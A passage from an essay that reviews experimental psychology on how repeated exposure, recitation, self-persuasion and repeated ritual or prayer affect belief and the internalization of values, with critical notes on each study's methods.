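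The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. Repeated statements are easier to process, and people have learned from experience that ease and truth tend to go together, so they mistake the ease that comes from repetition for a sign of truth. In support of this, people also rate new statements as truer when the font is easy to read. The effect reverses when experimenters teach participants to associate ease with falsehood.

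In a newer account, the referential theory, the ease comes from links in memory. Reading that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days links "giraffe" and "425 days", and each repetition strengthens the link. But fluency may not explain everything. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, people judging statements for fakeness rated repeated ones as more fake. Familiarity may support whichever judgement the setting suggests.

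Both accounts allow the wording to vary as long as the meaning stays the same. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.36 when the second encounter used identical words and 0.63 when it kept only the gist. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording, so these results suggest only that exact wording is not necessary.

### How much each repetition adds

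Most of these experiments repeat a statement three times or fewer, which makes them a poor model of a liturgy. Hassan and Barber repeated statements up to 27 times. In their second experiment, 57 American adults under 36 read trivia statements on a screen for four seconds each and rated how interesting they were. A week later, the participants rated the truth of those statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

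| Times seen in the first session | Average truth rating a week later | Average change per extra viewing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | – |
| 1 | 4.26 | +0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | +0.065 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.007 |
| 27 | 4.87 | +0.017 |

A single viewing raised the average rating by 0.62 points. The next eight viewings together added 0.52, and the 18 after that added 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

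Hassan and Barber describe the pattern as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of encounters adds roughly the same amount to the rating. A logarithmic curve never levels off completely, so it would be a mistake to extend this one to a lifetime of worship. Fitted to the five averages above, it gives a rating of about 3.84 + 0.33 × ln(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of earlier viewings. For someone who has said a creed weekly for fifty years, *n* is 2,600 and the formula gives a rating of 6.4, which is above the scale's maximum of 6.

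If repetition affected belief in creeds the way it affects belief in trivia, a weekly churchgoer would get most of the increase in perceived truth within about two months. Any effect of the following decades of recitation probably comes from a different mechanism.

### Time, spacing and attention

Repetition can help people internalize values only if its effect lasts. In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 567 people at intervals from immediately after the first session to a month later. The illusory truth effect appeared at every interval but shrank as the interval grew. Across the whole literature, Ye and colleagues found no steady decline. They estimated the effect at 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. Studies with different delays also differ in other ways, so Henderson and colleagues' direct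 comparison is the better guide.

Researchers know less about the effect of spacing, which is important for a daily or weekly ritual. Hassan and Barber mention preliminary results from their laboratory in which repetitions spread over time made statements seem truer than repetitions close together did. They did not record the order of the statements in their own two experiments, so those experiments cannot show whether spacing made a difference.

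What people do when they first read or hear a statement seems to matter more than the delay. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 when participants simply read or heard the statements and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. When participants had to judge whether each statement was true, the effect fell to 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This reduction may wear off after about two days.

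The effect is therefore strongest in people who don't think about what they hear, much like the worshippers in Whitehouse's account of routine ritual. Such worshippers could come to find their doctrine more plausible without ever considering it. The Cairo women thought hard about their prayers, so this mechanism should affect them less, and their commitment must come from something else.

### Repeating an argument

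A sermon gives reasons as well as assertions, and hearing the reasons again gives people a chance to think about them. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty (1979) tested the effects of this kind of repetition in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*. In their first experiment, participants heard a persuasive message one, three or five times in succession, or not at all.

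*What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?* summarizes the second experiment, in which 193 students sat in language-laboratory cubicles and listened to a well-argued case for increasing their university's funding. Some heard that the university could do this without raising tuition, while others heard that it would cost them $70 more per quarter. They rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, then had three minutes to write down what they had been thinking.

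The students' agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell, whichever version they had heard. Their counterarguments decreased and then increased, while their off-topic thoughts kept increasing. The number of arguments they could recall was almost unrelated to how much they agreed, so these students could learn a message thoroughly without being more convinced by it.

According to Cacioppo and Petty, the early repetitions let listeners work out what the arguments imply and see their merits. After that, listeners become bored or feel pressured, and they start looking for objections. This goes further than Whitehouse's tedium effect, since bored listeners turn against the message itself. But five hearings in one sitting are more likely to bore people than sermons heard a week apart.

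If repetition works by making people think about a message, it should help strong arguments and hurt weak ones, because extra hearings expose flaws as well as merits. Cacioppo and Petty found this pattern in 1989. In 2001, however, Teresa Garcia-Marques and Diane Mackie found that people examined a repeated message less carefully. According to Claypool and colleagues, the message in that experiment opposed government controls on American industry meant to reduce acid rain.

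Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, reconciled the two findings by varying how much the topic mattered to the listeners. Repetition widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments when the topic mattered, and narrowed it when the topic didn't. A parishioner who worries about her soul may therefore judge a familiar teaching more critically than a neighbour who cares less about it. Petty and Cacioppo proposed in 1986 that attitudes people reach by weighing arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and withstand opposition better than attitudes based on superficial cues. If they are right, the more critical listener is also more likely to internalize the teaching, provided that the arguments are good.

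Varying the message can delay boredom. David Schumann and colleagues (1990) varied either the presentation or the arguments in advertisements for the same product. Changing the presentation helped when viewers had little reason to think about the product, and changing the arguments helped when they had more reason to. A preacher who repeats a message can vary it in the same two ways, with new illustrations or new reasons.

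Variety does not help if people resent the attempt to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which people read an interview with the founder of a microcredit system, who claimed one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust and worked against the gain.

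*How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* reports a similar result from a longer experiment on a message much closer to a value. Participants saw campaign advertisements against distracted driving daily for nearly two weeks. They thought more about the content and resisted it more than people who saw unrelated messages, but their attitudes were no different. Their anger rose steadily as the exposures continued.

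### Repeated accounts of wrongdoing

Moral teaching relies heavily on stories of people behaving badly, such as Cain's murder of Abel in Genesis or the fraud cases often used in corporate ethics courses. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested what happens when people encounter the same accounts repeatedly.

Researchers sent 607 Americans five text messages a day for 15 days. Each message contained a headline about corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and participants replied with how interesting they found it. On day 16, participants rated 16 false headlines, eight from the messages and eight new, on scales from 0 to 100. Counting this last reading, they had seen each repeated headline two, four, eight or 16 times.

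Repetition raised the average truth rating from 47.33 to 51.12 and lowered the average unethicality rating from 80.85 to 79.40. As usual, early repetitions had the most effect on both ratings. Participants felt less angry about wrongs they had seen before, which statistically accounted for most of the drop in unethicality ratings, and finding the wrongs less unusual accounted for a smaller part. Only three participants guessed that the study was about exposure and moral judgement, so participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

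The moral repetition effect here is a drop of 1.5 points out of 100, about half as large as in comparable laboratory experiments, and nobody came to think that harming animals was acceptable. Pillai and colleagues suggest that a small shift could still matter when millions of people read the same story, but a teacher has little reason to worry about telling a cautionary tale twice.

The result suggests that moral text that keeps recounting the same misconduct may make readers surer that it happened and less disturbed by it. Telling different stories might not solve the problem. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to persist when people read different descriptions of the same wrong, though they did not test this. Describing many kinds of wrongs might even make misconduct in general seem more common, and people tend to judge common behaviour less harshly.

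The headlines, however, reported each wrong act without commentary, whereas moral teaching usually says that the act was wrong and often explains why. Repetition might make the statement "Cheating customers is wrong" seem truer while making a story about cheating customers less upsetting. The experiment used only the stories, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger. If fading emotion is the main cause, repeated stories of kindness might also move people less, which would favor devoting more of the text to reasons.

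### Whether values behave like facts

Nearly all of this research on perceived truth uses statements of fact. For years, psychologists cited a 1989 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues as evidence that repetition affects opinions in the same way, although the key result did not reach statistical significance. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, tested this in three experiments, each with more than 180 people.

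In the first two experiments, participants sorted statements into facts and opinions, played Tetris for five minutes and then rated how true the statements were. Repetition made the factual statements seem truer, but not the opinions. Repeated general opinions that participants had correctly labelled, such as that the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s, even seemed slightly less true than new ones.

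In the third experiment, participants sorted the statements by topic instead, and the difference between facts and opinions disappeared. Repeated facts, general opinions and political opinions all scored 0.12 points higher than new ones on a seven-point scale. People who do not notice that a statement is an opinion seem to treat it like a fact. The evidence is not strong, because every participant saw the same statements repeated, and those statements could explain the gap if they were slightly more believable to begin with.

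Some of the political "opinions" were also close to factual claims. One was that the death penalty is among the best deterrents to violent crime, which a criminologist could try to check. "Executing people is wrong" is a purer statement of value. A commandment such as "Honour your father and mother" is neither true nor false, so the standard truth rating does not apply to it. Riesthuis and Woods note that researchers have not yet tested whether people agree more with repeated opinions, which would be the natural measure for a value.

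Even for facts, these experiments address some tests of internalization better than others. Many participants rate statements online, where they have nobody to please, so the effect is probably not compliance. An internalized belief should also withstand contrary pressure. A Christian who gave up the creed as soon as someone told him it was wrong would not have internalized much of it. But in the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed, when experimenters indicated that a statement was false, for example by attributing it to an unreliable source or correcting it afterwards, people on average rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, but stronger signals reversed the advantage of repetition.

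These researchers come closest to measuring conduct when they ask people what they would share online. According to PsyPost's *Repeatedly seeing fake news headlines reduces ethical disapproval towards them*, Daniel Effron and Medha Raj found that people thought it less unethical to share fake headlines they had seen repeatedly. In three of their four experiments, participants were also more likely to say they would like and share such articles, even though the researchers had told them the articles were false. Repetition can therefore make people more willing to do something without first convincing them of a claim. But these participants became more willing to do something they would otherwise have had scruples about, which is different from acquiring a new scruple.

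These experiments did not test whether people come to regard a repeated statement as part of who they are. That question would make little sense for statements about topics such as the gestation period of a giraffe.

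## Laboratory experiments on saying things one may not believe

A churchgoer hears the creed and also says it herself, in the first person, in front of people who know her. Saying it could change her beliefs in ways that have little to do with familiarity. For instance, she may feel bound by what she has said, or think of reasons for it while she is talking. Psychologists have tested these possibilities since the 1950s, usually by getting people to argue for something they reject, because a change of mind is easier to see in people who start out opposed.

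### Reading a script and making up one's own case

The closest laboratory counterpart to recitation is a pair of experiments by the American psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King. In 1954 they had male students take turns giving a talk from a prepared outline, acting as sincere advocates of its conclusion while the others listened. The topics were the effect of television on cinemas, the supply of meat and the prospects for a cure for the common cold. Speakers moved further towards the outline's view than listeners did on cinemas and meat, but not on the cold. Janis and King noticed that speakers on the cold had added less material of their own than speakers on the other topics.

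In 1956 they ran a follow-up with a script about military service, a topical issue for young American men at the time. After reading it silently, some students read it aloud, others put it away and made the same case in their own words, and a comparison group did neither. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) summarize the two experiments in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, reporting that people who improvised changed their opinions more than people who only heard a speech or who read a prepared one aloud while concentrating on their delivery.

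A congregation saying the Nicene Creed is much like the script readers, since the wording is fixed and people have to keep time with one another. Two of the rabbis who discussed Rabbi Eliezer's saying about "fixed" prayer, Rabbah and Rav Yosef, thought he meant prayer to which the person cannot add anything new. A believer who gives her testimony or prays aloud in her own words is closer to the improvisers.

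It is less clear why improvising had more effect. Satisfaction with speaking well does not seem to explain it, because the script readers, who had the easier job, were more pleased with their performance than the improvisers but changed their opinions less. Effort may contribute, if people come to value what they work hard at. Philip Zimbardo tested this in 1965 by having students speak while they heard their own voice through headphones after a short delay, which makes people stumble. Those who had to struggle against the delay changed their opinions more than those whose delay was barely noticeable.

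Janis and King preferred a third explanation, that improvisers convince themselves by thinking up arguments. Someone acting as an advocate looks for good arguments and sets objections aside for a while. She also knows better than a scriptwriter which arguments she finds convincing. In 1968 Anthony Greenwald and Rosita Albert found that people remembered their own improvised arguments better than other people's, and thought their own were more original. Festinger and Carlsmith considered Janis and King's own evidence for this explanation suggestive but inconclusive.

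In the experiment reported in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, improvising a role produced more change than passive exposure only when the issue was important. This would be encouraging for religious teachers, whose subjects are important to most of the people who attend. However, many of the views in this research were forecasts or policies, and people may find it easier to persuade themselves that there will be fewer cinemas than to persuade themselves to love their enemies.

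### Dissonance and self-perception

Leon Festinger offered another explanation, the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it unpleasant to have two conflicting thoughts and try to get rid of the conflict. A man who thinks a policy is foolish but knows he has just praised it in public has such a conflict. Since he can't take back the speech, he can resolve it by changing his mind about the policy. But if someone paid him well for the speech or threatened him, he can explain why he gave it without changing his mind.

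Festinger and Carlsmith expressed dissonance as a fraction, D / (D + C). D stands for the thoughts that clash with what the person said, and C for those that justify saying it, such as a reward. If D and C are both 1, the fraction is 0.5, and if a larger reward raises C to 9, the fraction falls to 0.1. The theory therefore predicts the greatest change of mind when the pressure is barely enough to make the person speak.

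Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. His self-perception theory explains the change in attitude without any role for discomfort. A man who hears himself praise a policy for almost no money concludes that he must like it, but if he was paid a large fee, he concludes that he did it for the money.

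On either theory, the husband who says the creed to please his wife has little reason to start believing it, because he knows why he says it. The Syrians who praised Hafiz al-Asad had even less reason to start believing what they said. Someone who joins in a prayer for no particular reason is more likely to come to believe it.

### One dollar and twenty dollars

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour putting spools on a tray, emptying it and filling it again, then another half hour giving square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then asked some of them to stand in for an absent assistant by telling the next participant, a woman who secretly worked for him, that the tasks were enjoyable. He paid them either $1 or $20. They had a sheet of suggested phrases but had to hold a real conversation. When the woman said that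 a friend had found the experiment boring, most of them assured her that it was very interesting.

Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know what anyone had been paid asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 to +5. Students who had not spoken to the woman averaged −0.45. Those paid $20 averaged −0.05, which was not significantly different, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35.

Festinger and Carlsmith checked whether the $1 students had persuaded themselves by arguing harder. Two people who did not know how much each student had been paid rated recordings of the conversations. The $20 students scored slightly higher on all five ratings, including how persuasive they were.

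This became one of the best-known experiments in psychology, but it had only 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith also excluded 11 students from the analysis, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Two of the seven had told the woman that the tasks were really boring and that they were supposed to call them fun. Excluding people who won't say the words tends to leave a sample of those who find the words easiest to accept. Festinger and Carlsmith saw the same kind of problem in Kelman's comic-book experiment, where some pupils did not write what the experimenter wanted and larger rewards made more of them comply. The pupils who complied for a small reward may have differed from the rest before they wrote anything.

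### The replication in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly stopped varying the payment and instead varied how free people felt to refuse. People who could easily have refused can't hold anyone else responsible for what they wrote, so dissonance theory predicts that they will change their minds more. A typical experiment from 1983, by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, had ten students per group and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

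Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of that experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In almost every laboratory, the students learned that their university was considering a substantial increase in tuition fees. One group had to list arguments for the increase. A second group was given the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that whether to do it was completely up to them and had them sign a form. The remaining students, who were also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. Everyone had up to five minutes. At most laboratories, the students had already given their opinion of the increase in a survey at least a week earlier.

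The main analysis included 3,822 students after exclusions. All three columns below use scales of 1 to 9, and higher attitude scores mean more support for the increase.

| Task | Felt free to decline | Attitude afterwards | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the increase, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argue for the increase, simply told to | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
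| Write about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The students noticed how much choice they had, but this had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Arguing for the increase did change attitudes, making students who had freely done so 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote about other policies, and students without a choice moved just as far. The result was much the same when Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had disobeyed the instructions, and it did not vary significantly between laboratories.

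Researchers had treated choice as essential for decades, and the replication was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small effect of the usual manipulation. A defender of the older theory could still point out that students who simply received an instruction rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, and that an order backed by a penalty might have produced a difference. The replication also did not test payment, so the $1 result still rests mostly on smaller and older studies.

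The students' feelings do not support dissonance theory much either. Those who argued for the increase felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, as Festinger would have expected. But if discomfort had driven the change, the most uncomfortable students should have changed the most, and they liked the increase least. Vaidis and colleagues take the discomfort as evidence against self-perception theory, which has no role for it, but people could feel uncomfortable and still draw conclusions about their own attitudes from what they wrote.

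The simplest explanation seems to be self-persuasion, meaning that students who spent five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees found some of them convincing. Vaidis and colleagues consider this plausible but cannot confirm it, because no group copied out someone else's arguments. Such a group would have shown whether the students needed to think of the reasons themselves, as King and Janis's improvisers did. The change was also small. The average student who argued for the increase still firmly opposed it a few minutes later, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

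### Repeating what one already thinks

Most people who recite a creed in church do not reject it, so experiments in which people express an attitude they already hold are more relevant to them. In these experiments, the researchers did vary the number of repetitions.

In 1984 Martha Powell and Russell Fazio had students mark their attitudes to various issues on rating scales zero, one, three or six times. The students then had to state their position on each issue as fast as they could. The more often they had expressed an attitude, the faster they answered. This could matter outside the laboratory, because an attitude that comes to mind quickly is more likely to affect what a person does. Fazio and Carol Williams found that in the 1984 American presidential election, voters who answered questions about the candidates quickly were more likely to vote in line with their answers.

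James Downing, Charles Judd and Markus Brauer reported in 1992 that repeatedly expressing an attitude also makes it more extreme. In 2003 Rob Holland and colleagues found that repeated expression makes people more certain of their attitudes, apparently because they take the ease with which an attitude comes to mind as a sign that they really hold it. This resembles the fluency explanation of the illusory truth effect, except that people draw a conclusion about themselves instead of about a fact.

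The wife who believes the creed may therefore become surer of it by saying it, and think of it more readily during the week. These experiments give no reason to expect the same of her husband, because the participants chose their own answers and he says words that someone else chose. If he silently disagrees with each line, he might even be rehearsing his disagreement, although none of these experiments tested that.

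### Statements that people cannot accept

Self-help books often recommend repeating positive statements about oneself. Joanne Wood, Elaine Perunovic and John Lee tested this advice in 2009. Students wrote down their thoughts and feelings for four minutes, and some also had to tell themselves "I am a lovable person" each time they heard a sound like a doorbell, every 15 seconds. Among students with low self-esteem, those who repeated the sentence ended up in a worse mood than those who did not. Students with high self-esteem felt slightly better if they repeated it.

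Wood and her colleagues suggested that a statement too far from what people think of themselves reminds them of evidence against it. In a further experiment, students with low self-esteem felt better when they could consider how the sentence was untrue as well as how it was true. The harm is uncertain, however, because Flynn and Bordieri reported in 2020 that they had failed to reproduce the original pattern. It is safer to conclude that repeating a kind sentence does little for people who don't believe it. These experiments also mostly measured mood, which is only indirect evidence about belief.

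Repeating a statement very fast can make people believe it less. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Titchener observed that a word said over and over soon becomes mere noise. In 2004, Akihiko Masuda and colleagues applied this observation by having eight students each reduce a painful thought about themselves to one word and say it aloud rapidly for about 30 seconds. Afterwards the students found the thought less believable and less upsetting, and the change was greater than when they distracted themselves or tried to control the thought.

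The students had also heard an explanation of how the technique works, which may have influenced their ratings. A creed is much longer than one word, and people say it more slowly. But the experiment shows a case where saying something more often went with believing it less. Someone who quickly repeats a short prayer fifty times in a row may be closer to Masuda's students than to Powell and Fazio's.

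### A dull task and three kinds of support

Daily recitation is often tedious, and teachers can present a tedious duty in different ways. Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, studied whether the presentation affects how people take on such a duty. Participants watched a computer screen for dots of light and pressed a key whenever one appeared. The experimenters varied three supports independently:

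- a meaningful reason for doing the task;
- an acknowledgement that the participant might find it boring;
- wording that conveyed choice and avoided pressure, such as "you should" or "you have to".

Participants later had time to themselves, when they could continue the task or do something else. The experimenters recorded how long they continued and asked them in a questionnaire how much choice they had felt, how important the task was to them and how much they had enjoyed it. Each support led people to do more of the task when they no longer had to.

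The time alone could not show why participants continued, so the experimenters looked at whether their behaviour matched their questionnaire answers. Among participants with two or three supports, those who continued longest tended to feel free, value the task and enjoy it. The experimenters called this behaviour integrated. Among those with one support or none, people who continued longer tended to report less choice, importance and enjoyment. They seemed to be driving themselves to do something they did not value, which the experimenters took as a sign of introjection.

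This is a clever way to separate two kinds of private persistence that look the same from outside. The method is indirect, though, because a correlation across a group cannot show what any one participant felt, and nobody asked the participants about guilt. The experiment also studied key presses, not values, and lasted only one session.

*Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) reviews studies of more serious learning. In one, fifth-graders who expected a graded test on a text memorized more of it than children who were not told to learn it, but forgot so much within a week that the advantage disappeared. In another, medical students took a course on attending to patients' psychological and social circumstances. Students whose reasons for learning became more their own also endorsed the course's values more strongly, and this was still evident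 two years later. Students' motives and values at the end of the course also predicted how they treated a simulated patient five months later. These outcomes are much closer to internalization than a rating of tuition fees is, but the students were not randomly assigned to their motives.

Freedom of choice seems to help in this research, but it made no difference in the 39-laboratory study by Vaidis and colleagues. Both findings could be right if freedom affects whether people willingly keep doing something more than whether they agree with an argument they have just written. The 39-laboratory study had a far larger sample, so the case that choice causes belief is weak. Whether it causes willing practice has not been tested at that scale.

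The evidence is better for the effect of the speaker's own thinking. People moved towards a view when they had to find reasons for it, and repeated expression strengthened attitudes they already had. Neither process requires a fixed text. Spending an afternoon explaining the creed to a class of teenagers, and answering their questions in his own words, might do more to change the husband's mind than another year of reciting it on Sundays.

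## Trials of rituals and prayers practised for days or weeks

Some researchers randomly assign people a practice to do at home for one to six weeks, which is closer to religious life than a single laboratory session. Random assignment avoids the problem with the Cairo women, who had chosen their own devotions. But the participants still chose to join a study, and some of the studies advertised for people who wanted to change.

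### A ritual with no history

In *When novel rituals impact intergroup bias*, Hobson, Gino and colleagues (2017) invented a ritual and tested it with students at the University of Toronto Scarborough. In their first experiment, students first estimated the number of dots in some pictures. Over the following week, some learned a two-minute sequence of movements, which they believed came from an ancient culture. They took five deep breaths, bowed their heads, swept their hands away from their bodies and raised their arms, doing most of the movements five times. The others spent the same amount of time answering questions.

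Everyone then came to the laboratory in small groups. The experimenter told them that they had underestimated the dots and so belonged to the red group, and that a blue group of overestimators was next door. There was no blue group. The students who had learned the ritual performed it once more. They started ten seconds apart because moving in unison can by itself make people more cooperative.

Finally, each student received $10 and could send any part of it to a partner shown in a photograph on a screen. The experimenter would triple the amount sent, and the partner chose how much to return. Students therefore gained money by sending it only if the partner was fair. Each student played once with a red partner and once with a blue one.

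A second experiment compared a simple ritual with an elaborate one that involved two coins and a cup of water. The researchers left out any mention of the ancient culture and told students that the study was about movement and thinking. In a third experiment, students performed the original ritual once, in the laboratory.

| Experiment | Practice | Students | Sent to own group | Sent to other group | Gap |
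|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original ritual, daily for a week | 42 | $6.30 | $5.29 | $1.01 |
| 1 | None | 58 | $6.10 | $5.82 | $0.28 |
| 2 | Elaborate ritual, daily for a week | 29 | $6.38 | $5.66 | $0.72 |
| 2 | Simple ritual, daily for a week | 30 | $6.10 | $5.79 | $0.31 |
| 2 | None | 31 | $6.40 | $6.47 | −$0.07 |
| 3 | Original ritual, once | 66 | $5.34 | $4.94 | $0.40 |
| 3 | None | 53 | $5.23 | $5.05 | $0.18 |

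In the first experiment, the students who performed the ritual favoured their own group significantly more than the others did. The differences between conditions were not quite significant in the second experiment (*p* = .08) and clearly not significant in the third, although the researchers had preregistered their prediction of an effect. They conclude that a ritual must be both elaborate and repeated to produce bias, but they call their support for this modest and mixed.

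The support for an effect of repetition may be weaker still. No experiment assigned some students to perform a ritual daily and others to perform the same ritual once, so the evidence comes from comparing the first experiment with the third. The ritual widened the gap by 73 cents in the first and 22 cents in the third. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, these effects differ by about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Students who performed the simple ritual for a week showed no significant bias, so repetition alone does not seem to have been enough. The researchers also excluded 17 students from the ritual groups of the first two experiments for practising fewer than three times, which left the more conscientious students.

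In a fourth experiment, Hobson and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 50 students as they watched other people win and lose money. Contrary to prediction, an early signal did not differ with the group of the person being watched. A later signal did, but only among students who had practised a ritual, and the researchers urge caution about this result.

Journals have retracted several other papers by one of the four co-authors, Francesca Gino, because of concerns about the data. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report the sources of their data, Michael Norton and Michael Inzlicht both say that she took no part in collecting data for these four experiments. Inzlicht adds that she did not analyse the data either, and that the paper accurately reported its weak results. Hobson, who ran the experiments and the statistics, did not provide information about this paper.

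The first experiment slightly supports Whitehouse's view that routine ritual produces group identification. The students made their choices at a computer and thought their own money was at stake, so they were less likely to be merely complying. But the gestures did not express any value for the students to adopt, and nobody had taught them to favour the red group. If reciting "love your neighbour" together works in the same way, it could lead a congregation to trust outsiders slightly less than its own members.

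### A month of imaginative prayer

The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann did fieldwork in the Vineyard, a network of evangelical churches whose members expect God to speak to them when they pray. Members told her that prayer had changed them. A sceptic could say that people in such churches only learn to talk that way, as the husband has learned to say the creed.

*Prayer as Inner Sense Cultivation* (Luhrmann and Morgain, 2012) describes a four-week trial. Luhrmann recruited 104 people, mainly from four congregations near San Francisco, through notices for people "interested in spiritual transformation". Most had been praying for 15 minutes a day or less. During the trial, participants listened to recordings for half an hour a day, six days a week.

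Fifty-six participants listened to recordings of guided prayers that used the imagination. On the track for Psalm 23, a voice asked them to look at the shepherd's face, smell the grass and listen to the birds, then paused so that they could talk to him. The other 48 listened to academic lectures on the Gospels. All participants were also told that there was a third discipline, so that those assigned the lectures would be less likely to guess that they were the comparison group.

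Afterwards, 39 of 53 people in the prayer group said they had experienced God more as a person, compared with 17 of 48 in the lecture group. Ten people in the prayer group clearly described overwhelming emotion that they associated with God, compared with two in the lecture group. The prayer group also reported more images and physical sensations from God. The prayer group was better at spotting letters that flashed past in computer tests that Luhrmann ran with Howard Nusbaum and Ronald Thisted. A month later, its members were still more likely to say that the practice had changed their faith.

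The groups did not differ in whether they had heard from God at all that month, or in whether he had spoken to them through circumstances or put thoughts in their minds. People in the lecture group were more likely to say that God had spoken to them through scripture. Each group seems to have had more of the experiences it had practised for. Luhrmann describes the differences in unusual sensory experiences as "not strong" in her report to the trial's funder, available on the grants database Grantome. Six people in the prayer group had a meaningful experience of this kind, compared with one in the lecture group.

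The prayer changed how God felt to people who already believed in him. One participant said of things in the Bible, "I believe they're real, but sometimes they become realer." In *Prayer, imagination, and the voice of God*, an interview in The Immanent Frame, Luhrmann distinguishes belief in a proposition from faith, which she sees as an attitude to the world, and says that evangelical practice is about changing faith. Her trial fits this, but it can't show that prayer leaves belief in doctrine unchanged, because the interviewer asked mostly about experiences and there were no unbelievers whom prayer might have converted. The wife who believes the creed might find God more present after such a month, but the trial included nobody like her husband.

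The interviewer asked about the same experiences that the prayer recordings cultivated, so people who had spent 12 hours imagining conversations with Jesus could probably tell which answers would count as success. One of the two people who coded the interviews also knew which group each person had been in. The lectures control well for content, since they also dwelt on Jesus's human friendships and pain, and hearing about these had much less effect. But they don't control for repetition, because the prayer group heard each of its four recordings about six times over 24 sessions, while the lecture group heard 24 different lectures. The prayer recordings also had music and asked people to imagine Jesus comforting them in their own past, either of which could have made God seem more like a person.

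Expectation also mattered. Before the trial, half of the 34 Vineyard members taking part said they heard from God daily, compared with two of the 13 Catholics. Luhrmann and Morgain argue that practice works together with a person's talent for becoming absorbed in what they imagine and with a "cultural invitation", a community's teaching that certain thoughts and feelings may come from God.

In a 2010 experiment, Frank Fincham, Nathaniel Lambert and Steven Beach measured an outcome closer to conduct. People in relationships prayed for their partner every day for four weeks, while comparison groups prayed without a set subject or thought positive thoughts about their partner. Those who prayed for their partner reported less romantic behaviour with other people. These controls are better than lectures because they suggest that neither praying in general nor thinking kindly of a partner explains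 the result. But participants reported on their own behaviour, and those who had prayed for their partner every day may have been more embarrassed to admit to flirting.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial Assessing the Psychological Benefits* (Plante, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) tested a daily reflection based on the Examen, a five-step Jesuit prayer. After two weeks, the 57 students who practised it reported more hope, meaning and satisfaction with life than 58 students on a waiting list. The questionnaires also covered compassion, the outcome closest to a moral value, but the researchers do not list it among the significant differences.

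### Repeating good wishes

In loving-kindness meditation, which comes from Buddhism, people silently repeat wishes such as "may you be happy", starting with themselves or someone they love and moving on to strangers and people they dislike. This is probably the closest a secular course comes to reciting a value.

Yoona Kang, Jeremy Gray and John Dovidio tested whether lovingkindness meditation reduces bias in *The nondiscriminating heart* (2014). They assigned 101 adults, none of them Black or homeless, to six weeks of practising the meditation, six weeks of discussing it or a waiting list. They measured bias against Black and homeless people with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words and pictures. Slower responses when a group shares a key with pleasant words count as a sign of bias. Bias fell only among those who practised.

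The discussion group in *Neural mechanisms of attitude change toward stigmatized individuals* (2021) talked about loving-kindness and compassion but did not practise. Without this group, the result would have been very hard to interpret, because people who take a loving-kindness course also spend weeks thinking about kindness and can guess what the researchers hope to see. The same was true of the discussion group, whereas people on a waiting list do neither. This is a little like comparing people who pray for their enemies with people who attend a study group on the Sermon on the Mount.

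The trial had only about 34 people in each group, and a fall in one group but not in another is weaker evidence than a direct difference between them. Lower stress statistically accounted for the reduced bias against homeless people but not against Black people, so part of the effect may have come from relaxation instead of the wishes. According to student notes on 1Cademy's *The Nondiscriminating Heart*, the attitudes people stated openly did not change significantly. Compliance would produce the opposite pattern, but faster responses to pictures do not necessarily show deeper acceptance. A 2019 analysis of 492 studies by Patrick Forscher and colleagues found no evidence that changes on such tests lead to changes in behaviour.

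Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reviewed 22 randomized trials of various kinds of meditation and pooled the 16 that reported enough data. They expressed effects as correlations, where 0 means that meditation made no difference. Compassion (0.37) and empathy (0.44) increased. The estimate for prejudice was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval that included 0 (−0.09 to 0.30), so the result in *The nondiscriminating heart* does not seem typical. Meditation had no reliable effect on aggression or on feeling connected to others. Some trials counted self-compassion as an outcome, although it is directed at oneself rather than at other people.

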